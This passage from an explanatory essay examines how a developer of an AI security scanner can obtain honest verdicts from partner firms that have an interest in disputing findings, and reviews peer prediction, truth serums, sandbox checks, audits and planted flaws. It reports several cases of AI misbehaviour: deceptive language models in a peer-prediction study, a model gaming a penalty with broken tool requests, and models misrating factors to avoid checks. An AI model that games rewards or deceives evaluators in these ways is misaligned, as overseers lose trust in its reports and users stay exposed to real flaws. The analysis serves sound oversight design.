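Kleine Buening and colleagues point out that several papers extend this approach to training on human feedback, including *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) by Haoran Sun and colleagues. Hao and Duan object that payments make billing complicated. They also note that these papers assume labellers give feedback only once, whereas repeated requests give labellers more opportunity to manipulate the system.

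A more basic problem is that these payments encourage partners to be honest about what they want, not about whether a flaw is real. If leaving out the flaws were worth $8,000 to the partner, it could truthfully say so, pay $7,000 and get a scanner that doesn't report them. A firm whose flaws were expensive to repair could pay to avoid hearing about them, at a price that was fair to the other partners but not to the people who use its product.

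### Scoring a verdict against another reviewer's

The developer could instead reward partners for accurate answers to a factual question. Proper scoring rules do this when the truth eventually becomes known. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) shows how to use them when it doesn't. Its method, *peer prediction*, scores each person's report by how well it predicts someone else's report on the same item.

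Paying reviewers just for agreeing with each other doesn't work. Miller and colleagues show this with a numerical example about product reviews that also applies to findings. Suppose half of a scanner's findings are real, and reviewers judge 85% of the real findings and 45% of the false alarms to be real. A reviewer who thinks a finding is a false alarm should still expect a 54% chance that the next reviewer will call it real, so a developer that paid for agreement would encourage this reviewer to answer "real".

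In peer prediction, the developer turns each verdict into a forecast of what a second reviewer will say. If the first reviewer answers "real", the forecast gives a 71% chance that the second will also answer "real". If the first answers "not real", the forecast gives a 54% chance of "real" and a 46% chance of "not real". The first reviewer's score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the second reviewer's actual answer. The average scores are:

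| First reviewer's own opinion | Score for answering "real" | Score for answering "not real" |
|---|---|---|
| The finding is real | −0.60 | −0.67 |
| The finding is a false alarm | −0.76 | −0.69 |

The honest answer scores higher in both rows. A reviewer who thinks the finding is a false alarm still expects the second reviewer to lean toward "real", but less strongly than a "real" verdict would imply, so the honest answer produces the better forecast. The scores are negative because they are logarithms of probabilities, but the developer can add a fixed amount to every payment without changing the incentives.

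The calculation assumes that the second reviewer is honest. Honesty is then a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour. This is a weaker guarantee than strategyproofness, under which the first reviewer could not gain by being dishonest, whatever the second reviewer did.

To calculate the forecasts, the developer also has to know how common real flaws are and how often reviewers make mistakes. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating both from past ratings, but if those ratings are wrongful disputes, the forecasts will be wrong too.

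### Outweighing the gain from a dispute

In the example, a reviewer who thinks a finding is real earns only about 0.065 points more by saying so. If disputing it would save the reviewer's company $10,000, each point has to be worth at least $155,000 for an honest verdict to be more profitable. Miller and colleagues show that a developer can overcome a conflict of interest by scaling up all payments if it knows how much the conflict is worth.

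More accurate reviewers make this much cheaper:

| | Weak reviewers | Accurate reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Call a real flaw real | 85% | 95% |
| Call a false alarm real | 45% | 5% |
| Advantage of an honest "real" over a false "not real" | 0.065 points | 1.83 points |
| Value of a point needed to outweigh $10,000 | $155,000 | $5,500 |
| Average payment per finding, if reviewers never have to pay in | $94,000 | $11,000 |

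The last row raises every score just enough to make the lowest possible payment zero. The developer would then spend about $94,000 per finding to overcome a gain of $10,000 if reviewers are weak, and slightly more than $10,000 if they are accurate. Peer prediction therefore costs least for flaws that reviewers can judge easily, such as those with a working demonstration of the attack.

Miller and colleagues also explain how to balance the budget. If there are at least three reviewers, each can fund another's payment, so the developer pays nothing overall. Equally accurate reviewers then break even on average. But a reviewer that knows it is less accurate than the others will expect to lose money and may refuse to take part. A partner that gives verdicts as a favour to the developer might drop out even sooner.

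The developer also can't easily find out how much a partner gains from a dispute, and the amount varies from flaw to flaw. If the developer sets the payments to outweigh a gain of $10,000, partners will confirm minor flaws honestly, but a partner that could avoid a $200,000 recall by disputing a serious flaw will still dispute it. The remaining wrongful disputes would all concern the most expensive flaws.

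### When everyone answers "not real"

These rules also have a dishonest equilibrium, in which no reviewer gains by being the only honest one. Suppose all the reviewers in the first example answer "not real" to everything. Each scores −0.77 per finding. A reviewer who thought a finding was real and said so would score −1.24, because the forecast would have given the second reviewer's "not real" only a 29% chance.

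The reviewers would score higher, −0.63 on average, if they were all honest. Reviewers who care only about their scores therefore have a reason to prefer honesty, but partners that save money on every disputed flaw may not. The reviewers could score higher still, −0.34, if they all answered "real" to everything.

Reviewers can also end up in this situation without making any agreement among themselves. In *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025) consider reviewers who are paid for agreeing and whose evidence comes in degrees. In their example, each reviewer sees a number that combines the item's true quality with some personal error, both of which average 0. The designer asks reviewers to answer "high" if their number is above 0.1.

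A reviewer who sees 0.11 should answer "high", but expects only a 48% chance that someone else's number is above 0.1, and so does better by answering "low". As reviewers close to the line switch to "low", the line effectively moves up, perhaps to 0.13 and then 0.16. The same reasoning applies at each new line, until everyone answers "low" regardless of what they see. Partners paid for agreeing with one another might similarly demand more and more evidence before calling a flaw real.

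Later methods avoid this by comparing answers across several findings. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) describes one called correlated agreement. With only two possible answers, a reviewer's score is essentially how often it agrees with another reviewer on the same finding, minus how often their answers match on different findings. If both always answer "not real", they agree 100% of the time in both comparisons, so each scores 0. If half the findings are real, honest reviewers as accurate as the better group above agree about 90% of the time on the same finding but only 50% of the time on different findings, so each scores about 0.4.

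But reviewers can score even higher by sharing a bias. Suppose half of the findings involve an attacker inside the office, and both reviewers answer "not real" to those and "real" to the rest without checking any. Their answers always match on the same finding and match half the time on different findings, so they score 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Frongillo and colleagues mention this known problem and give the example of graders who judge an essay by its first word. A developer who uses this method could therefore reward partners for rejecting a whole class of flaws.

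Frongillo and colleagues also found that comparing answers across items usually makes the uninformative equilibria unstable, so reviewers would tend to move away from them. But in many cases only one useful dividing line between the two answers remains, and the evidence determines where it is. A developer might therefore be unable to use the payments to make partners apply a particular standard for "real". Frongillo and colleagues suggest asking for more detailed answers, such as low, medium and high, and converting them into two categories afterwards.

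Many peer prediction methods make honesty the best way to get a high average score. But if a developer gives a discount only to partners that score above some cut-off, a risky lie may be more likely to reach it. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues design methods under which honesty is best for anyone who prefers a higher score to a lower one, including people who care only about reaching a cut-off. Their guarantees assume that participants care only about their score, so they don't cover a partner that also saves money by disputing.

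### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, removes the need to know in advance how often reviewers make mistakes. People give their own answer and predict how many others will give each answer. They score well if their answer is more common than the group predicted, and they also score for predicting accurately.

Suppose 100 engineers from different companies judge a flaw in an open-source component that all their products use. Forty answer "real", although the typical prediction was that 25% would, so the score for that answer is ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47. Sixty answer "not real", compared with a prediction of 75%, so the score for that answer is ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22.

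This rewards honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. An engineer who considers the flaw real will usually expect more people to answer "real" than an engineer who doesn't. The first engineer therefore expects the group to underestimate how common that answer will be, which makes it seem the better answer to give.

Experiments suggest that the method can change what people report. In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, participants said whether they recognised items such as brand names and scientific terms, a third of which the researchers had invented. The scores heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise the invented items, and people whose pay depended on the scores answered more truthfully. This is encouraging, but saying whether you recognise a brand name is very different from admitting to a flaw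 that may be expensive to repair.

The method also needs many people to judge the same item, which may be possible for a flaw in a widely used open-source component but not for one in a company's private code. Even with a shared component, the engineers' employers may all want to avoid the same repair. If most of the engineers answer "not real" and expect others to do the same, that answer will be common but not surprisingly common, and the scores will provide little evidence of whether the flaw is real.

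### Private code may have no second informed judge

All of these scoring methods need somebody else who can judge the finding. For private code, the developer could hire an outside reviewer who agrees to keep it secret. But that reviewer may not know how the product works in practice, in which case peer prediction could penalise a partner for a correct verdict.

Suppose a finding describes a real bug in a component, but the partner knows that its product never runs the affected part, so it correctly considers the finding a false alarm. The partner expects a 90% chance that the outside reviewer, who doesn't know this, will answer "real". With the forecasts from the first example, the partner scores −0.64 on average if it honestly answers "not real" and −0.43 if it answers "real". The rule therefore encourages the partner to confirm a false alarm, and a scanner trained on its verdicts would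 learn to report more false alarms.

Miller and colleagues recognise that people may distort their reports if they have relevant information that the scoring method ignores. They suggest letting people report this information too, so that the forecasts can account for it. For example, the partner could explain to the outside reviewer why the product never runs the affected code. That would help an honest partner, but a dishonest one could use the explanation to mislead the reviewer, unless the reviewer could test it.

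The partner's own engineers would understand the code, but if the developer scored two of them against each other, they could easily coordinate their answers. A large customer of the router firm might be a better choice, because it can test the router on its own network and wants to know about any flaw that could let someone take over the device. But the router firm may not want its customers to see unrepaired flaws.

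### Language models as the other reviewers

AI models could judge a partner's private code without more people having to see it. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) used peer prediction to evaluate and train language models with a scoring method that doesn't require known correct answers. Several models answer the same question. Another model, the expert, estimates the probability of one model's answer, first without seeing any other answer and then after reading a second model's. The second model's score is the increase in the logarithm of that probability. An answer therefore scores well if it helps the expert predict other models' answers.

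The researchers tested this on 37,079 questions from 85 subject areas. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then used peer prediction to score answers from four copies of the original Llama model, one of which had instructions to deceive. The expert was a model with only 135 million parameters. Training the deceptive model to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each of 120,000 pairs restored most of the lost accuracy. This worked better than asking a model with 7 billion parameters to judge the answers directly.

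Small experts often worked better than large ones. Direct judging did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the size of the judge, but peer prediction still worked when they were more than 100 times the size of the expert. According to the researchers, small experts often did better because they are too weak to work out the answer themselves, so they rely more on the answer they read. An honest answer therefore helps them more, and a deceptive one misleads them more.

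Other results were less favourable. In one comparison, scores from an expert with half a billion parameters had a correlation of 0.19 with correct answers. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the correlation was −0.16, meaning that wrong answers tended to score higher. A 7-billion-parameter direct judge reached 0.24. Across topics within a subject, the correlation between average scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics but only 0.02 in the humanities. The researchers didn't test the method on software flaws, so it's unclear which subject a vulnerability report would resemble.

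The method can also fail if too many of the models are deceptive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert and four participants, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when two or more participants were deceptive. With a much smaller expert, honest answers mostly still scored higher, although the results were mixed when three of the four participants were deceptive.

Qiu and colleagues also prove that honest answers form an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected payoff. The theorem assumes that all participants and experts start with the same beliefs. A second theorem allows their beliefs to differ, but it requires a large and varied group and guarantees only that nobody can gain much by lying.

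These guarantees fail when the participant has outside stakes, because they treat the score as the participant's entire payoff. A partner that earns slightly more from an honest verdict but saves $10,000 by disputing the finding will still prefer to dispute it. The developer would have to multiply the payments, as in Miller and colleagues' method, until an honest verdict was worth more to the partner than disputing the finding.

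The assumption is more reasonable for a model in training, because the developer decides what earns a reward. A developer could have several models judge each finding and reward the scanner with their peer prediction scores, so that partners' verdicts played no part in the reward. But if those models had all learned from the same partners' verdicts, they might have learned to dismiss the threat of attackers inside the office. A scanner that correctly reported the router's password bypass would be in the minority, and could score worse than one that didn't report it.

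## Independent checks on disputed findings

Paying reviewers based on each other's answers works badly when they all gain from the same wrong answer. For many disputed findings, a developer can instead test the attack on a copy of the product. Other findings need an expert's judgement, or become clear only after somebody repairs or exploits the flaw.

### Rerunning the attack

Codex Security already tries to reproduce potential vulnerabilities in a sandbox before it shows them to the customer, according to OpenAI's *Codex Security*. A sandbox is an isolated computer environment where an attack can do no harm. A developer could rerun the attack there after a partner disputes a finding.

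Reproducing a reported software flaw has become cheap. In *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), AI agents tried to reproduce known flaws in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. They reproduced 47 flaws at one setting, at an average cost of $4.70 per case, and 56 at another, at $4.00 per case, including failed attempts. *NICE* (2026) describes a similar system with a limit of 90 minutes and $2 per flaw. One agent builds the vulnerable setup and the attack, and a separate agent runs the final test and gives the verdict, so the first agent doesn't grade its own work. Both systems worked on published flaws, so the agents could find public information about them. For a disputed finding in private code, they would have to start from the scanner's report.

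Complicated products are harder to rebuild in a sandbox. *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025) tested agents on 80 flaws in web software. The agents handled simple flaws in code libraries well but consistently failed when an attack needed several connected services and a login. Newer models probably do better, but the router's password bypass would still be one of the harder cases.

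A successful attack is strong evidence that a flaw is real, but a failed one only weakly suggests otherwise. Suppose half of the findings a partner disputes are real, and the sandbox reproduces 60% of real flaws and no false alarms. Of 100 disputed findings, the attack works for 30 and fails for 70. Twenty of those 70 are real, so a failure lowers the chance that a finding is real only from 50% to 29%. A developer that labelled every failure "not real" would train its scanner not to report flaws that are hard to reproduce.

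A sandbox also can't settle disagreements about design or policy. It can show that the router's administration page opens without a password, but not whether the firm should have expected attackers inside the office. Someone still has to choose which attacks to try and in what setup, and if those choices are based on a threat model that the partner has edited, the test might leave out the disputed attack. The developer could avoid this by testing the product as customers receive it, for example by buying one of the firm's routers.

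### Asking an outside firm

Experts can judge many findings that a program can't, but they are scarce. Anthropic's six outside firms had reviewed only about a sixth of Claude's candidate findings by November, and Anthropic describes human review as the step that limits the process. A developer would probably have to reserve outside review for disputes that the sandbox couldn't settle, and perhaps for only a random sample of those.

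*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes a procedure for classifying research papers that would also suit reviews of disputed findings. A person and an AI assistant independently classified the same 30 papers, and a third reader settled their 177 disagreements. This reader saw the two sets of answers in random order, didn't know which came from the person, and had to cite a passage for each decision. The reader sided with the person 174 times. Someone reviewing a disputed finding could likewise read the two arguments without knowing which came from the scanner and which from the partner, and have to cite the line of code or test result that decides the matter.

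Outside firms have interests too. The developer pays for the review and would like to hear that its scanner was right, and the partner may be or become a client of the same firm. The Gujarat trial suggests choosing the firm at random, paying it a fixed fee and having someone else repeat a sample of its reviews.

Confidentiality may be harder to deal with. A partner may refuse to let an outside reviewer read its code, or its contracts may forbid it. The reviewer could work on the partner's computers and tell the developer only "real", "not real" or "undecided", but then the developer couldn't check the reasoning. A reviewer who tested the finished product without seeing the code would miss some flaws and might not understand others.

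### When the checker shares the partners' bias

Chen and colleagues also analyse improving an AI system with one judge and then auditing it with another. Suppose the first judge is biased towards certain outputs, and the auditor shares a fraction λ of that bias. If the auditor's other errors average out, the audit overstates the improvement by λ times the increase in the first judge's bias.

In an invented example, a developer trains a scanner on verdicts from partners who dislike reports about attackers inside the office. The scanner stops making these reports, so its true quality falls by 10 points on a scale of 100. But the partners' bias in its favour grows by 20 points, so they rate it 10 points higher than before. An auditor's rating changes by −10 + 20λ:

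| Fraction of the partners' bias that the auditor shares, λ | Change in the auditor's rating |
|---|---|
| 0 | −10 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | +10 |

An auditor with only half the partners' bias would miss the decline entirely. Testing the scanner on new code wouldn't help, because the auditor would apply the same standard to that code.

Using an AI auditor from another company doesn't guarantee a low λ. Chen and colleagues mention a study in which an AI judge learned to accept wrong answers that judges from other model families also accepted. They conclude that λ can be estimated only by comparison with a reference whose errors are unrelated to the bias. The reference could be an automated test, an expert panel with measured agreement, or a fixed set of examples with known answers.

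### Planting flaws with known answers

A developer can create examples with known answers by hiding real flaws among the findings that a partner judges. With permission from the partner's management, it could add flaws to a copy of the code that nobody will ship. It could also use findings that an outside firm has confirmed, without telling the partner's engineers which ones they are.

If the partner disputes 12 of 40 such flaws, the estimate of w is 12/40, or 30%. The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves such an estimate, is

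√(0.3 × 0.7 / 40) ≈ 0.07,

so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 16% to 44%. That is a wide range for setting rewards. If a disputed report costs 1, the reward for a confirmation that cancels the effect of wrongful disputes is 1.4 at the low end of the range and 2.6 at the high end. Halving the width of the range would take about 160 planted flaws.

Estimates for particular types of flaw are even less certain. If 8 of the 40 flaws were serious and the partner disputed 6 of them, the estimated dispute rate for serious flaws would be 75%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 97%. The developer should also plant some false alarms, because otherwise a partner could pass the test by confirming everything.

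The test fails if the partner recognises the planted flaws, because it can confirm those and keep disputing the rest. If a partner disputes 60% of real findings but recognises half of 40 planted flaws, it will dispute about 12 of the 40, so its measured w will be about 30% instead of 60%. If it recognises all 40, its measured w will be zero.

The partner's engineers may have little difficulty recognising planted flaws, because they know their own code and its change history shows who added each line and when. Planting flaws also wastes engineers' time, and a planted flaw that ships by accident puts customers at risk. Genuine findings that an outside firm has confirmed are harder to recognise as tests, but they may also be easier to prove than most findings, so the partner might judge them more honestly than the rest.

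### Quiet patches and later attacks

Later events sometimes show that a problem a company dismissed was real. A Windows shortcut file can contain a command thousands of characters long, but Windows used to display only the first 260 characters in the file's properties. Attackers filled that space with blanks and put the harmful part after it. In March 2025, Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative disclosed that 11 state-sponsored groups had used this trick, in some cases since 2017, according to The Hacker News (2025). Microsoft first said that the flaw didn't need immediate attention, then that it wasn't a vulnerability, because the user has to open the file and Windows warns that the format is untrusted. However, Windows now displays the whole command.

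ACROS Security, which publicised the change, first dated it to November 2025. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Silently Mitigated Exploited LNK Vulnerability* reports that ACROS later learned Microsoft had deployed it in June, perhaps activating it gradually. If so, Microsoft was already changing this behaviour when it published guidance on 1 November defending its decision not to patch. A developer relying on such evidence would have waited about eight years from the first known attacks, and might then have missed the repair.

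Unannounced changes are harder still to prove in a cloud service, where outsiders can't compare the old code with the new. In March 2026, the security researcher Justin O'Leary reported that a user with limited backup rights could take full control of a group of computers in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft rejected the report, according to Windows Report's *Researcher Claims Microsoft Silently Patched Azure Backup for AKS Vulnerability*. O'Leary later documented new permission checks and attacks that no longer worked, but Microsoft said "no product changes were made" (Sharma, 2026, *Microsoft rejects critical Azure vulnerability report, no CVE issued*).

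An attack shows that a danger is real but may not settle who is responsible for it. Ray is free software that spreads AI work across many computers, and by default anyone who can reach its control interface can run code there without logging in. Its maintainers consider this a design choice because they intend Ray only for strictly controlled networks. The router firm's engineer made the same argument about the office. According to MITRE's *ShadowRay*, attackers exploited the missing login between September 2023 and March 2024. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a new campaign in November 2025, when more than 200,000 Ray servers were exposed to the internet. Some of those servers were decoys, and Lumelsky and Elbaz work for a company that sells protection against such attacks. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, has since added an access token, which it recommends but leaves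 off by default.

A scanner that reported the missing login would have been right about the danger, so it shouldn't lose reward for the report. But the attacks don't show that Ray's maintainers were dishonest, since many victims had ignored the maintainers' instructions.

### The CVE Program's dispute procedure

Eight days after Lumelsky and Elbaz published their account, VulnCheck issued a new CVE number for Ray's missing default login, then withdrew it six days later at MITRE's request. NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) gives two reasons: the flaw was not a valid vulnerability "based on the vendor's product security model", and the new number conflicted with the existing one. The dispute procedure thus accepted the vendor's threat model even though attackers were exploiting the same behaviour.

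Under the CVE Program's (2022) dispute procedure, anyone who objects to a record first sends written reasons to the organisation that issues CVE numbers for the product. That organisation has three business days to acknowledge the objection and normally five more to decide. The objector can then appeal to higher levels, up to a council whose decisions are final. If an objection is valid but the organisation won't change the record, an issuer of last resort marks it "disputed". Under the policy, a patch doesn't prove that a bug was a vulnerability.

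Vendors that issue their own CVE numbers are therefore the first to judge disputes about their own flaws. Stenberg (2026) writes in *a CVE dispute* that in curl's case "it is we who decides", and welcomes this because it ended bogus CVEs. Vendors don't always get their way, though. In one case the CVE Board discussed, a vendor and another issuer disagreed about a report, and the other issuer eventually published the record.

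The procedure leaves many disagreements unresolved. By runZero's count, issuers rejected only 18 of the CVE records for 2025 after a dispute, while far more kept the "disputed" tag. In October 2025, members of the CVE Board (2025) discussed permanently disputed records. Some suggested that a group with several perspectives should make the final decision, while others preferred to show both views and let readers decide for their own circumstances. Showing both views may be enough for readers, but a developer still has to choose a reward or leave the finding out of training. The procedure also can't help with findings that a partner keeps confidential, because CVE records are public.

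### How large a penalty has to be

Checks give a partner a reason to be honest only if a wrongful dispute has consequences. Suppose such a dispute gains the partner G dollars, the developer checks it with probability a, and failing a check costs the partner a penalty of F dollars. On average, the partner gains G − aF by disputing, so it does better to be honest if

aF > G.

If G is $50,000, a 5% chance of a check requires a penalty above $1 million, and a 50% chance requires one above $100,000.

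This assumes that every check gives the right answer. If checks recognise only 60% of real flaws, as in the sandbox example, the penalty has to exceed $167,000 when the chance of a check is 50%. Checks can also penalise honest partners by mistake. If they wrongly overturn 5% of correct disputes and aF is $50,000, each correct dispute costs the partner $2,500 on average. A partner with 80 correct disputes would expect to lose $200,000, and might confirm some false alarms to avoid being penalised.

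A supplier would probably struggle to impose such terms. The partner is its customer and can buy another scanner. The partner would also have to agree to the penalty in a contract, and few firms would risk $1 million on an engineer's ten-minute judgement. Even if one agreed, courts in many countries won't enforce penalties far out of proportion to the harm.

A discount might be easier to agree on. The developer could take $100,000 off the yearly price for partners whose disputes pass its checks. But a partner can lose the discount only once a year. A partner that gains $50,000 from each of ten wrong disputes makes $500,000 and risks only $100,000.

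A developer that can't raise the penalty can still make a check more likely. It could rerun the attack for every disputed finding, at about $5 per attempt. For flaws that the sandbox reliably reproduces, the penalty would then only have to exceed $50,000.

Publication is another consequence when the software is open source. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic aims from January 2027 to publish critical and high-severity flaws within 30 days of reporting them, and others within 45. If a maintainer doesn't respond within 15 days, Anthropic aims to involve an outside coordinator and then publish on schedule. A paying customer probably wouldn't accept publication of flaws in its private code.

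### Letting partners set priorities

The developer can also reduce what a partner gains from answering "not real". In April 2026 alone, Mythos found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in Microsoft's widely used document-sharing program, SharePoint, according to a ProPublica story republished by Techdirt. Microsoft couldn't patch bugs as fast as Mythos found them. A company in that position needs a way to postpone fixing real bugs without denying that they are real.

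Suppose $45,000 of the $50,000 gain comes from avoiding a repair and $5,000 from avoiding a written admission. If answering "real, but not now" postpones the repair just as well as answering "not real", the partner gains only $5,000 by lying. With a 50% chance of a check, a penalty above $10,000 is then enough to deter the lie. Claude Security's "accepted risk" option already works roughly like this.

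The partner's verdict would then determine the order of repairs, while independent evidence determined the label that the developer uses in training:

| Verdict and evidence | Training label |
|---|---|
| "Not real", but the attack works on the product as sold | real |
| "Not real", and a reviewer confirms what stops the attack | false alarm |
| "Not real", and nobody has settled the question | none yet |
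| "Won't fix" | real |

A partner gains little by admitting to a flaw that doesn't exist, so a developer can usually accept "won't fix" as evidence that the finding was real. The developer similarly needs to decide when to accept a partner's judgment of severity. Anthropic generally defers to maintainers on severity, but if it has credible evidence that attackers are exploiting a flaw, it aims to publish within seven days however the maintainer rates it.

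If unsettled findings were left out of training, the data would contain few design flaws, because a sandbox detects a crash more easily than a poor design decision. The scanner might also learn to write reports that nobody can test, much as Composer learned to make broken tool requests that escaped a penalty. To prevent this, the developer would have to send a random share of the unsettled findings to human reviewers.

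### Records that nobody can quietly change

After an attack, either side might want to rewrite its records. The router firm could change "not real" to "accepted risk", and the scanner's developer could raise the severity it originally assigned. Hash commitments make such changes detectable. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a document. Changing a single letter changes the code, and nobody can feasibly produce another document with the same code. Someone can publish the hash of a secret document and reveal the document later. Anyone can then recalculate the hash to check that the text hasn't changed.

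Anthropic publishes hashes for findings that it has reported or plans to report, and its ledger had 7,349 entries by 2 November. Each sealed document can include the description, the steps to reproduce the flaw, a hash of the demonstration attack and the severity ratings from Claude and the outside firm. Anthropic says that if the firm later changes its rating, the public page shows the new rating beside the sealed one. The hashes of withdrawn findings stay in the ledger.

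However, the "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the company calculated or published the hash. Outsiders can therefore verify only that a document existed by the time they saw its hash. They also can't use the hash to check whether a finding is true or the ledger is complete. VulnCheck complained that the ledger at one point gave CVE numbers for only 14 of the published findings, although they all had one.

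A developer could publish a hash of its list of planted flaws before the partner judges any findings. The partner could publish hashes of its verdicts and reasons before it learns which ones the developer will check. The partner would need to add a long random string to each verdict before hashing it, because otherwise anyone could hash "real" and "not real" and see which matched.

### Checking code with no findings

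If the developer checks only disputed findings, a partner can avoid a check on a serious finding by not responding to it, so the developer also needs to check some unanswered findings. A scanner that has stopped reporting a type of flaw is a bigger problem, because it produces no findings of that type to dispute or check.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a similar problem in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*. They asked language models to rate how much each part of a question, such as each number in a mathematics problem, had influenced their answer. To check a rating, the researchers changed the part it described three times and measured how often the answer changed. They assumed a checker would have the resources to test only some of the ratings.

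Concentrating checks on the parts that the model called important would favor a model that rates every part as zero, because it would attract no checks and lose no points. Even an honest rating loses points on average when someone checks it, because three changes give only a rough measurement. If changing a part truly alters the answer half the time, the average loss for an honest rating is 0.5 × 0.5/3, or about 0.08.

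Zhang and colleagues calculated that, across 4,000 cases, a model's best strategy was to falsely rate 37% of the parts as zero. When the choice of what to check didn't depend on the ratings, honesty was always best. Using 10% of the same budget for these independent checks made about 98% of the ratings honest. They proved only that honesty then beats complete silence, but in their calculations it also beat partial distortions. A bonus for each reported part didn't work, because it encouraged the model to exaggerate parts that had no influence.

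Five commercial models mostly followed these incentives when they could see what each choice would earn, but did so much less often when they had only a description of the rule. A scanner could still learn to follow the incentives through training, without understanding the rule.

A developer could therefore reserve a fixed share of its checking budget for code in which the scanner reported nothing. An outside firm could examine this code, or the developer could use another scanner that hasn't learned from the same partners. The 10% figure may not apply here, because missed flaws can be rare. If one in 200 of these files contains a serious flaw, checking 100 at random will find none about 60% of the time. The developer could check risky code such as login pages more often, as long as it sets the proportions without looking at the scanner's reports.

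It could also test every new version of the scanner on code with known flaws before release. This requires no verdicts from partners, and would quickly reveal a version that no longer reports flaws that can be exploited from inside the office, if the test code contains enough of them.
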